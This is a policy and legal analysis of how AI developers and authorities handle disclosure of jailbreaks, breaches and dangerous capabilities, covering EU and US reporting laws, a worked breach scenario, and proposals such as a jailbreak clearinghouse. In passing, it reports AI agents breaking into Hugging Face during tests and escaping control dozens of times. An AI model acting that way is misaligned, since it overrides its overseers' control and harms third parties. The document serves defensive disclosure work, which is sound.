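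The jailbreak that led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 was at the first stage, as far as the public evidence shows. Amazon's researchers had found it through testing, so even if all these laws had been in force, none would clearly have required Anthropic to report it as an incident. Anthropic's later promise to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks goes further than the law requires. The Cyber Resilience Act might have applied if a China-linked group had used the jailbreak, as officials reportedly suspected, and the attack had come after 11 September. A test result showing that a model has a dangerous capability is also not an incident under these laws, though developers may have to include it in the documents they publish or send to regulators.

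Requiring a report only after someone exploits a vulnerability keeps the number of reports manageable. If developers had to report every jailbreak, officials would receive huge numbers of trivial ones and hold a collection of working prompts that hackers would want to steal. China requires companies to report software flaws within two days of learning of them, which has raised suspicion that intelligence agencies use the reports. A legislature could limit both the number of reports and the risk of misuse by requiring reports only of the most severe universal jailbreaks, without the working prompts, but it would first need an agreed way to grade jailbreaks by severity.

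Many of the duties also start only when the company becomes aware of an attack, so a company that doesn't monitor its systems may have less to report. If one of Anthropic's outside workers had misused a model during the eleven months when their systems had no filters or logging, Anthropic might never have learned enough for a reporting deadline to start.

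## What can a company do when two authorities demand opposite things?

A company that learns of an attack may have to deal with several authorities, and they may disagree about who else should know. A data protection authority usually wants the victims told quickly, while a security agency may want the company to say nothing until there is a patch. The company can often satisfy both because their demands concern different facts, people or dates.

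### When do two demands really conflict?

Two demands contradict each other only if one authority orders a company to tell certain people a certain fact by a certain date, and another forbids it to tell them until after that date. If the demands cover different people or different facts, or the ban ends before the deadline, the company may be able to obey both.

Sometimes the demands conflict only on timing. If a law gives the company ten days to write to users and an agency wants a week of silence, the company can write on day eight. Sometimes the demands concern different audiences. If a regulator wants a full report and an agency wants to keep the flaw from the public, the company can file the report in confidence. In other cases the demands concern different details. Users need to know that someone read their mail and which passwords to change, while the agency mainly wants to hide how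 the attackers got in, so the company can leave that out of its notice to users.

Whether a company can delay also depends on how the deadline is worded. The Cyber Resilience Act sets a fixed limit of 24 hours, but the GDPR requires a company to tell people about a high-risk breach "without undue delay", which allows a short wait if there is a good reason.

A company should also find out whether the agency is giving an order or making a request. An intelligence agency's request can be hard to refuse, but it doesn't cancel a legal duty. The company can reasonably ask the agency to put in writing what must stay secret, from whom, until when, and under what legal power.

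Real contradictions are most likely between countries. A legislature that creates a duty to disclose can make exceptions for its own police and intelligence agencies, but it has little reason to make them for another country's. A Chinese manufacturer that sells software in the EU could face contradictory demands if Chinese officials held it to their ban on sending unpublished details of flaws abroad.

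### Who can grant a delay?

Many disclosure laws contain a delay clause, which lets someone postpone a required notice if publishing it now would harm security or an investigation. Other laws waive the notice entirely in some cases.

| Law | What can wait | Who decides | For how long | What they must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Passing a report to other countries' response teams | The national team that first receives it | As long as strictly necessary | Sharing would do more harm than good, and one of several listed conditions applies |
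| US securities rule | The public filing | The US Attorney General | 30 days, then 30 more, then 60 more for national security only | The disclosure itself poses a substantial risk |
| California's data-breach law | Notices to residents | A law-enforcement agency | Until the agency decides that notice won't compromise its investigation | Notice would impede a criminal investigation |
| US health-privacy rules | Notices to patients | A law-enforcement official | The time given in a written statement, or up to 30 days after an oral one | Notice would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security |
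| GDPR | Individual messages to people affected | The company, though the authority can overrule it | No time limit | Attackers can't read the data, the high risk has gone, or a public notice would work better because contacting everyone is impractical |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions for the Cyber Resilience Act. The response team must first decide that the danger of sharing a report outweighs the benefit, and that restrictions on who may pass it on wouldn't be enough. At least one of these must also be true:

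- the manufacturer expects to have an effective remedy within 72 hours;
- the report contains enough information for someone to build an attack;
- the team can send its counterparts a partial version that still lets them protect people;
- the team is acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure, and those involved haven't yet agreed to share more widely.

If the team relied on the first condition and the remedy doesn't arrive within 72 hours, it must share the report anyway. Under the second and third conditions, it must share the full report once a remedy exists. If no remedy ever exists, there is no deadline, but the delay must be strictly necessary. The team must immediately tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it intends to share. It can also withhold a report from one country's team if that team has been hacked or runs outdated software.

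A manufacturer can ask for this delay but can't grant it to itself. The delay covers only sharing between the authorities, so the manufacturer still has to send its own reports on time and tell affected users.

ENISA normally sees the whole report even when other national teams have to wait. In particularly exceptional cases, such as when wider sharing would harm a country's essential interests, the manufacturer can ask that ENISA receive only an outline of the 72-hour notification. The outline names the product and describes the general nature of the attack.

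In the United States, the securities rule's national-security delay is narrower than its name might suggest. The Department of Justice (2023) asks whether disclosing the incident publicly would be dangerous, rather than whether the incident itself is. Even a devastating attack could therefore fail to qualify for a delay if the attackers' method was already widely known. The department also expects that prompt disclosure will often help investors and public safety.

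To delay its filing, the company sends a written request to the FBI, though in some circumstances a government agency can do so instead, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Another law firm, Skadden (2023), warns that a company still waiting for an answer has to meet the usual four-day deadline, so it may need to approach the FBI before it has finished investigating. The Attorney General can approve a delay of up to 120 days in total, or 60 if the danger is only to public safety. After that, the company needs an order from the SEC, as Paul, Weiss explains. A separate ban on disclosing classified information takes precedence over the filing rule, according to an article on Mondaq.

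*Cybersecurity* (2024), a legal blog post, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies had used the delay "several times" in its first six months. One public example is AT&T, which disclosed in a July 2024 filing that attackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It filed about twelve weeks after learning of the theft, because the Justice Department had approved delays in May and again in June. Requiring a new decision for each extension is a sensible safeguard because officials have to explain why secrecy is still necessary.

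Delays for law enforcement are easier to get. California's law doesn't require a judge's approval or an end date. The health-privacy rules are stricter, since a delay requested by telephone ends after 30 days unless the official follows up in writing. In Europe, guidelines from the data protection authorities let a company wait to tell people if police advise that early notice would harm an investigation. Most of these provisions are written for criminal investigations, so an agency that wants to watch a foreign hacking group for intelligence purposes may not qualify.

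The GDPR's exceptions are not designed to protect an embargo. A company doesn't have to notify victims if encryption makes the stolen data unreadable, or if it has acted quickly enough to remove the high risk. Neither exception helps when attackers have already read someone's mail, and the data protection authority can order the company to tell the victims. EU countries can pass laws that restrict the duty to tell individuals where national security or a criminal investigation requires it, but they can't use this power to remove the duty to notify the data protection authority.

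The AI Act's confidentiality rules require authorities that receive information under the act to protect trade secrets, national security and ongoing investigations, ask only for what they strictly need, and store it securely. A company therefore has a weaker excuse for keeping a dangerous finding from the AI Office. But these rules don't stop the company from telling the public or excuse it from a duty to do so under another law.

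### Which authority is in charge?

A company may also be unsure which authority has the power to give it orders. ChatGPT's leak of chat titles in March 2023 led to a three-year dispute about this in Italy.

After press reports, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing data about people in Italy. Because OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU at the time, the Garante reasoned that the company should have notified the authority in every EU country where the breach affected users, including 440 in Italy, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for this and several other alleged violations, including training its models on personal data without a proven legal basis. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

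The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision in March 2026. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish authority at that point, as other countries' authorities had done. The Garante had argued that only continuing violations moved to Ireland, while finished ones stayed in Italy. The judge objected that this would require authorities to examine the substance of each violation to determine which of them had jurisdiction.

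The court didn't decide whether OpenAI should have reported the breach. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

The rule the court applied helps companies with one recognised EU base. A single lead authority handles their cross-border data cases, so they are less likely to get opposite orders from Rome and Dublin. Companies without a recognised base may have to deal with every national authority separately. The lead authority has no power over cybersecurity agencies or consumer regulators, so the rule can't settle a dispute with either.

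The case shows that a company can also appeal an unwanted order to publicise something. OpenAI's duty to run the campaign was suspended automatically when it went to court, while the fine was suspended only after OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. Pausing a publicity order makes sense because nobody can undo publicity if the order turns out to be unlawful. But an appeal is a poor option when it would delay a warning that users need immediately.

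### Can a company stay silent without misleading customers?

Consumer regulators object when a company makes people believe that a product is safer than it is, and the recent American lawsuits against OpenAI are mostly about this. Regulators rarely need a company to publish an unfixed flaw.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also accuse OpenAI of failing to adequately disclose known risks (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Most of the alleged harms involve children, dangerous medical advice or suicide. Some complaints also cover guardrails that are easy to get around and AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brings a separate claim over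 OpenAI's testing of such agents.

Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is closer to a conflict over security secrets. It concerns the July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

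The state also complains that OpenAI answered investigators' subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

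If the state's account of the subpoenas is right, OpenAI will need a better reason for those redactions than the danger of helping attackers, because investigators can agree to keep documents confidential or ask a court to protect them. OpenAI may have other reasons, such as a promise to another company whose systems the messages describe, but it could explain those to the investigators without revealing the redacted text.

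OpenAI has faced questions from several authorities about the same incident. A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites press reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. A company in this situation needs one agreed record of the facts, because the authorities may compare its answers.

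These cases suggest that a company can usually respect an embargo without breaking consumer law if it stops making claims it knows are false. Saying nothing about a flaw for a week is easier to defend than telling customers their data is safe. But silence can also mislead customers if the company keeps selling a feature it knows attackers are exploiting.

### A worked example: the email assistant

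Suppose a company sells an AI assistant as a phone app that can read and send its users' email. The company's European base is in Ireland, and its shares trade in the United States. Attackers have used a flaw in the assistant to read mail in 3,000 accounts in Ireland, France and California. The flaw is in an open-source component that other companies' assistants also use, and the patch will take about a week. It also weakens the safeguards that stop the assistant from helping with cyberattacks.

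At 9 a.m. on Monday, the company confirms that attackers have read users' mail. This starts the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines and the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. The company notes the time, preserves its records and disconnects the assistant from all users' email. The attackers will probably notice the disconnection, but they can no longer read mail through this product, so telling users about the problem becomes much safer.

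At 1 p.m. on Monday, an American security agency calls. It is watching the attackers and worried about the other assistants that use the same component. It asks the company to say nothing for two weeks and, if possible, to reconnect the email so the agency can keep watching.

The company refuses to reconnect the email, because deliberately leaving people's mail exposed would conflict with its GDPR duty to protect their data. It asks the agency for a written explanation, which confirms that the request has no legal force. The company offers to keep quiet about the component, the attack method and the agency's interest, but not to hide the theft from the people who wrote the stolen mail.

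By 5 p.m. on Monday, users have noticed that the feature is missing. Someone in customer support posts two false claims, that the company is doing routine maintenance and that everyone's data is safe.

The early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act is due at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The company tells the Irish response team and ENISA that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its app, and lists the EU countries where the app is sold. It doesn't need to explain how the attack works yet.

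At 11 a.m. on Tuesday, a state attorney general's consumer office objects to the support message. The company replaces it with a correction saying that it disconnected email because of a security incident and will contact the people affected. It also removes advertisements that call the email feature secure or promote the assistant's safeguards against cyberattacks. None of this reveals how the flaw works, so the agency has little reason to object.

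**On Tuesday at 2 p.m.**, the company privately warns the component's maintainers and, through a coordinator, the other companies that use it, so they can switch off the vulnerable function. It must do this before users get a detailed notice, because an AI agent might find the flaw from a hint.

At 4 p.m. on Tuesday, the company sends the Irish data protection authority a first notification, before Thursday's deadline. The GDPR lets the company add details later. The authority wants users told quickly because their mail may contain medical information and password-reset links. The company shows the draft notice to the security agency and gives it until Wednesday morning to point out any dangerous wording.

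At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the company writes to the 3,000 users. It tells them that someone read their mail through the assistant, on what dates, which passwords to change, and what kinds of fraud to look out for. If the police had said that notices would impede a criminal investigation, the company could have postponed any that California's breach law required. This would have achieved little, because users in Ireland and France would already be talking about the breach.

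At noon on Wednesday, the directors decide that the breach is material to investors, so the SEC filing is due the following Tuesday. The agency could ask for a delay, but it would have to show that the filing itself is dangerous. That would be hard because thousands of people have already received notices and the filing can leave out the technical details.

At 9 a.m. on Thursday, the company completes its notification to the data protection authority and sends the second Cyber Resilience Act report, which describes the flaw and the attack in general terms. It marks the report as highly sensitive and asks the Irish response team not to pass the full text to France and other countries yet.

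The team can't rely on a remedy within 72 hours, because that period ends on Sunday morning and the patch is due on Monday. It could send the other teams a partial version of the report that names the function to switch off. But if it decides that switching off the function is already an effective remedy, it would have to share the full report.

The patch comes out the following Monday. Once the other companies have installed it, the company publishes a fuller account, including how long the flaw had weakened its safeguards.

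| Who hears | When | What they learn | What the company leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish response team and ENISA | Tuesday and Thursday | That attackers are using the flaw, then its general nature and the available remedies | A working attack, unless the team needs one |
| Companies that use the component | Tuesday | Which function to switch off | Whose mail the attackers read |
| Consumer office | Tuesday | The correction, and in confidence the facts behind it | How to exploit the flaw |
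| Data protection authority | Tuesday to Thursday | How many people are affected, the likely harm and the company's response | Technical details that it doesn't need |
| Affected users | Wednesday | That someone read their mail, and how to protect themselves | The component, the method and the agency's interest |
| Investors | By the following Tuesday | The nature, scope, timing and likely impact of the breach | Technical details that would help attackers |

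The law handles the weakened safeguards worse than any other part of this case because, as with a jailbreak, no law clearly requires an incident report before serious harm follows. The company doesn't mention the safeguards in Wednesday's notice, because knowing about them wouldn't help users protect their mail and might encourage others to try to exploit the flaw. Leaving them out is reasonable for a week, provided the company has withdrawn its claims about them.

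### When there is no lawful answer

Now suppose the American agency can issue a binding order, and it forbids the company to tell anyone outside the US government that attackers read the mail. The Irish data protection authority orders the company to tell users at once. The orders cover the same fact, the same people and the same week, so the company can't obey both.

Irish law might contain an exception that let the company wait if the security agency were Irish, but an American order has no such effect in Ireland. An SEC delay wouldn't help either, because it only postpones the filing to investors. Telling users in Europe but not in California would still break the American order, and the news would reach California within hours.

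The company can ask the agency to narrow the order, for example to cover the attack method but not the stolen mail. It can also ask the two authorities to talk to each other, or ask a court in either country to suspend one of the orders. If none of this works in time, the company has to choose which law to break. All this is harder if the order forbids the company to reveal that the order exists, because the Irish authority would then see only an unexplained refusal.

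Withdrawing the product can limit the damage by protecting people from further attacks and stopping the company from selling something it can't describe honestly. But the first victims won't learn from the withdrawal that someone has read their mail.

### Apple and the British order

Apple faced a secret order of this kind in Britain, although it concerned access to data, not a flaw. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, these notices can require a company to keep the ability to hand over users' data in readable form, and the recipient may not reveal them.

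Apple offered a feature called Advanced Data Protection, which encrypted iCloud data so that Apple couldn't read it. The company could not keep that protection intact and also give the British government access. It withdrew the feature in Britain instead of building a way around the encryption, as the digital-rights group EFF (2025) recounts. British customers lost some protection, but they weren't left relying on encryption that Apple had secretly broken. Apple could announce the withdrawal without confirming the government's order, though most people who had read the news could guess the reason.

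The secrecy also limited what Apple could tell the US government. In a letter to the British court hearing the case, quoted by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), US Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson wrote that Britain let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff but prohibited it from discussing the matter in more detail with Congress. Limiting the audience is a normal way to reconcile secrecy with a need to know, but here the government that wanted the secrecy also chose which American officials could hear about it.

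Apple challenged the order, and the Home Secretary first argued that even the existence of the lawsuit should stay secret. The Tribunal rejected that argument in April 2025. The *Financial Times* later reported that Britain had issued a second notice covering only British users. Apple's first claim ended because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

The government still refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed, saying that an answer would damage national security. The Tribunal's rules forbid it to publish anything that would cause such damage. The Tribunal had also held in 2025 that it was "bound to accept" the Home Secretary's view of the danger unless that view was irrational or legally flawed.

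On 19 November 2026 the Tribunal nevertheless confirmed that Apple had received a notice. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the Tribunal tested the government's evidence and found it unconvincing. Newspapers had reported the order, apparently from government sources. The government said it had investigated and found no such source, but gave no details. It also produced no assessment showing that the information released in April 2025 had done any harm. The judges remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" knew about the order (Stanciuc, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, 2026).

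The Tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice was lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Its ruling on secrecy doesn't mean that a leak always removes the reason to stay silent. If a newspaper reports that a flaw exists, attackers may still not know how to exploit it, whereas the disputed secret in this case was mainly that the notice existed.

The Tribunal's procedure could be useful for disputes about AI flaws. The Tribunal held one part of the hearing in public, another without the campaign groups that had joined the case, and a third without Apple. When it excluded a side, a lawyer appointed to assist the Tribunal made arguments that supported that side's interests. The judges put the substance of their reasoning in a public judgment and the sensitive details in secret ones.

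A court could use the same method to decide whether a security agency needs a company to keep a breach secret from its users. The court would have to act much faster, though, because official confirmation of Apple's order came 21 months after the first press reports, and a company may have only 72 hours to report a breach.

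## Who should learn what, and when?

Courts and regulators usually deal with a dispute over secrecy after it has begun. Developers, researchers and governments could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance who will hear about a finding. They would have to decide separately who learns of its existence, severity, remedy and method.

### A timetable for two findings

The table below gives a suggested timetable for disclosing a universal jailbreak that works on several companies' hosted models. An asterisk marks a point on which experts or organisations disagree.

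| Recipient | Existence | Severity | Remedy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | At once | At once | Develops it | At once, in writing |
| Other affected developers | At once* | At once | As soon as one company has a fix that works | At once* |
| Government evaluator | Within days, if the jailbreak is severe* | Within days | When it is ready to test | Only if the evaluator will test the jailbreak itself* |
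| Business customers | When they need to act, otherwise with the public | Same | Before a fix changes how the product behaves | Never |
| Affected users | At once if attackers have reached their data, otherwise with the public | Same | With the warning | Never |
| The public | After the fix, or after about 60 days* | Same | In general terms | No working prompt* |

The developer needs the jailbreak method in writing so that it doesn't have to guess which report officials are relying on, as Anthropic had to with Fable 5. Business customers may notice a fix before they hear about the jailbreak, because a new classifier can block harmless requests, as Anthropic's did. A warning about blocked requests needn't reveal how the jailbreak worked.

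Experts disagree most about when to tell other developers and governments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want all affected developers and the relevant government bodies to be told at the same time, but under Anthropic's biology bounty, the finder may not tell any of them without Anthropic's consent. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for early warnings. These warnings would probably include reports of a jailbreak that nobody has misused.

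The 60-day deadline for telling the public comes from Transluce's policy, while the biology bounties set no deadline. Software researchers often publish the attack method some weeks after a patch, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts confidential. Confidentiality seems right for jailbreaks, which can still work after a fix.

The second table covers a test showing that an unreleased model can give serious help with a biological weapon. Here "remedy" means anything that reduces the danger, such as limits on access, and "method" means the test questions and the model's most useful answers.

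| Recipient | Existence | Severity | Remedy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | At once | At once | Decides on limits before release | At once |
| Other developers | Before release* | In general terms | Which safeguards worked | How to run the test, without the answers |
| Government evaluator | Before release* | Full results before release | Planned limits, before release | Enough to repeat the test* |
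| Defenders, such as hospitals | Before the public* | As much as they need to prepare | As soon as they can use it | Rarely |
| Business customers and users | At release | At release | At release | Never |
| The public | At release* | A summary at release | The limits on the model | Never |

California requires a public report by the time of release, while *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends giving defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of a dual-use capability. A developer can do both only if it finishes testing well before the release or delays the release.

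*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants wanted to share general lessons widely but keep detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Some suggested basing how much detail each recipient gets on their security clearance or legal mandate. Legal mandate seems the better test for biological risks, because hospital staff would be among the first to respond to an attack and few of them have a clearance.

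### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would carry out most of the first timetable. It would work in four stages:

1. It accepts reports all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are and getting them to agree to limited confidentiality terms.
2. It grades each jailbreak by a standard written with input from all the leading developers. Outside specialists check whether the model's answers are really dangerous.
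3. It notifies all affected developers and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, under an embargo that allows a reasonable time for a fix. It also helps developers share defences, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
4. After the embargo, it pays the finder, helps them publish their work with credit, and publishes statistics for each model, including how long fixes took.

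The finder would have to file only one report, and no single company could suppress it. A reward also gives finders an alternative to selling a jailbreak to criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Anthropic itself has raised the danger of such sales. The identity checks would deter people who want to stay anonymous, but the clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports without paying for them.

The participating developers would fund the bounties. If each company paid for jailbreaks of its own models, it would save money whenever the clearinghouse gave a low grade. A yearly fee based on revenue would avoid this because it wouldn't change with the grades. But the clearinghouse would still depend on the companies it was grading, and they would have helped to write the standard. Organisations with the right skills may also already have developers as clients. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests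 models for OpenAI, though also for the EU's AI Office. Government or charitable money for the grading staff would make the clearinghouse more independent.

Along with the average time to fix, the clearinghouse should publish how many jailbreaks remain open and roughly how old they are. If a company fixes nine jailbreaks in five days each but leaves a tenth jailbreak open for 200 days, its average is still five days if the clearinghouse counts only finished fixes.

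An earlier proposal, Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), would publish more. Its "Disclosure Coordination Center" would keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. This would work well for a flaw such as racial bias in medical imaging, because hospitals could take precautions and attackers would gain little. An entry on a working jailbreak would have to leave out the method.

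### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source form that sends one report to many organisations. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form lists the authorities to contact and ends there, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

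Otherwise the form asks only questions that fit the case. The finder has to fill in six fields but can complete up to 30. Longpre and colleagues found that existing forms ranged from seven fields at one of OpenAI's channels to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model's version and whether the finder reached it through a website, an API or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

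FLARE-AI then suggests recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, including CERT/CC. The finder can send the report to any of them or download it and send it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

FLARE-AI doesn't grade anything, so it is cheap to run and gives companies little to influence. But the recipients have to reproduce each flaw and coordinate a fix, which takes a lot of work, and CERT/CC already has too few analysts for Gold Eagle.

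The suggested recipients can include incident databases, some of which publish what they receive. A finder who sent one of these a full jailbreak prompt could accidentally end the embargo. FLARE-AI could reduce this risk by removing the method from copies sent to public databases.

There is little evidence yet about how well the FLARE-AI reporting form works. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had found before. The designers then fixed the problems these researchers ran into, such as confusing terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option. This helped make the form easier to use, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

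The form also works better when finders know which model a product uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward reports to its developer or say whose model it is and where to report flaws.

### Sharing between developers

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is already in use. Its members signed it in March 2025, and in May 2026 the Forum listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement lets them share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, about attempts to break into or manipulate models, and about dangerous capabilities. A company may use the information it receives only for safety and security, for example to improve its safeguards or tests.

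The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that even before the agreement, the Forum had helped warn researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared whole collections of jailbreaks and that this had helped them improve their models' safety.

The Forum didn't say how many jailbreaks members had shared or how quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) had called the details of how the agreement was used unclear, and they still are. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, but their finding doesn't contradict the Forum, because sharing under the agreement is confidential.

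The agreement is a sensible way to share the method, since the people who receive it can build a defence. But the companies being judged run the Forum, so it is a poor source of information for the public. The agreement also left out SpaceXAI, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers.

### Secrecy that expires

A simpler reform would be to put an end date in the non-disclosure agreements that researchers already sign, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. The date must be set in advance, because if secrecy lasted until the jailbreak was fixed, a company could extend it by never declaring the jailbreak fixed.

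This would restore the limited embargoes used in software security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who document how non-disclosure agreements in bug bounties are eroding that practice.

The agreement should also specify what happens when a company rejects a report. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty in 2026, users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse after a rejection. A company that says a finding isn't a real jailbreak has little reason to keep the finding's existence secret. The researcher should be able to publish a general description of the finding and the company's reason for rejecting it, but should still withhold the prompt in case the company is wrong.

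An end date takes almost no effort to add, but the company writes the contract and has little reason to weaken its control. Researchers could refuse to sign without one, though many may need the reward or the access. A clearinghouse could help by requiring the same terms from every participating company.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

A researcher who has to stay silent may later need to prove what they knew and when. They can do this with a cryptographic commitment, a more careful version of the hashes that Anthropic published for some of the flaws found by Mythos Preview. The researcher writes a separate document *m* for the existence, severity, remedy and method, adds a long random number *r* to each, and computes a hash:

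*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

The researcher publishes the four short strings, ideally through a service that records the date. To reveal the severity later, for example, they publish the severity document and its random number, so that anyone can check both against the matching string. The document describing the method can stay secret forever.

The random number prevents people from guessing what the document says. A document might say only that a particular model has a universal jailbreak, and without the random number, anyone who guessed that sentence could hash it and check for a match. The number must be different for each document and long enough that nobody can try all the possibilities.

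A commitment proves that a document existed by a certain date, but it doesn't prove that the document is true. A dishonest researcher could commit to a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct one. And once the developer has fixed a jailbreak, outsiders can't repeat the test on the old system. A clearinghouse could solve both problems by testing the jailbreak before the fix and signing the commitment, so readers would know someone independent had seen it work.

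A commitment requires almost no money or effort, and nobody has to trust the company. But it doesn't warn anyone, so the researcher still has to report the jailbreak.

### What if the list of open flaws leaks?

These methods of sharing differ in how much a thief could steal, whether they help with models that people have already downloaded, and whether they include foreign developers.

| Method of sharing | What a leak would expose | Open-weight models | Foreign developers |
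|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak clearinghouse | Working jailbreaks of many companies' models | Can warn hosting services and defenders | Could join, if they trust it |
| FLARE-AI | Nothing stored centrally, but recipients' copies could leak | Can notify the developer and others | Can receive reports once on its list |
| Forum's agreement | Members' shared jailbreaks | Can warn a member before it releases a model | Not members so far |
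| Expiring non-disclosure agreement | One company's reports | A set date works without a fix | An exception could let the finder warn them |
| Cryptographic commitment | How many findings exist | Can keep the method sealed | Anyone can use it |

The number of open flaws that a thief could find in a central store depends on how many arrive and how long each stays open:

open flaws = arrivals per month × average months until fixed

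If a clearinghouse received 20 serious jailbreaks a month and each took two months to fix, someone who stole its records could expect to find about 40 that still worked. If each took half a month to fix, there would be about ten. Pressing developers to work faster would therefore also limit the damage from a theft.

The clearinghouse could go further by deleting the working prompt once developers had it, and keeping only the grade and a cryptographic commitment to the prompt. The finder would keep the original in case of a dispute. A thief would then have to find and break into many researchers' computers instead of one database, though an individual's computer may be easier to hack.

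### Models that nobody can recall

Nobody can fix a jailbreak in downloaded copies of a model. A clearinghouse that received one report of such a jailbreak a month and kept every prompt would therefore hold 12 more working jailbreaks each year, which gives it an especially good reason to delete those prompts.

Jailbreaks matter less for open-weight models, because someone who has the model's files can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The model's capabilities matter much more. The best time to report a dangerous capability in such a model is before its release, while the developer can still withhold the files.

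After releasing a model, the developer can publish a safer version and ask hosting services to remove the old one. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adds that companies that rent out computing power can keep records, check customers' compliance and help enforce the rules. None of this stops someone who runs the model on their own machines, so defenders need an early and detailed warning.

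Findings about closed models can provide some of that warning. The cost of training a model with a given ability falls over time, so more developers can later build one. If a closed model can help make a biological weapon today, governments should prepare for a freely downloadable model that can do the same.

Open-weight models could also prolong an embargo. If a jailbreak works on both hosted and downloaded models, an embargo that lasts until every affected model is fixed would never end. It should end when the companies that host their models have blocked the jailbreak, or when the deadline passes. Announcing that the jailbreak existed would then add little to the danger from downloaded models.

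### Including foreign developers

A jailbreak that works on American models may also work on Chinese ones, but the existing channels mostly connect Western organisations. The Forum's six members are American companies or parts of them. Longpre and colleagues consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and their list included no Chinese AI developers. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Chinese company Zhipu AI is a founding member of a separate working group with Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance that sets rules for security and data sharing between AI agents.

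If Chinese officials treated jailbreaks like software flaws, a Chinese developer that received a working jailbreak from a clearinghouse might have to pass it to its government within two days. Chinese developers could in turn have doubts about a clearinghouse that also informs American agencies.

A clearinghouse could first tell the foreign developer which kind of harmful request gets through, then send the prompt once the other companies have blocked it. The delay should be short, because attackers anywhere can use the developer's model while it is still exposed.

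### Should developers decide, or the law?

Developers have a good claim to handle most reports themselves, because they can test and deploy a fix within hours, which no regulator can do. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad reporting laws would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones, and that short deadlines could produce unreliable reports if they don't allow companies time to find the cause. It also warns that companies will share less information with rivals if doing so can create a duty to report it to a regulator.

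According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to create their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could agree on common rules faster than a legislature, and the companies know the technology best.

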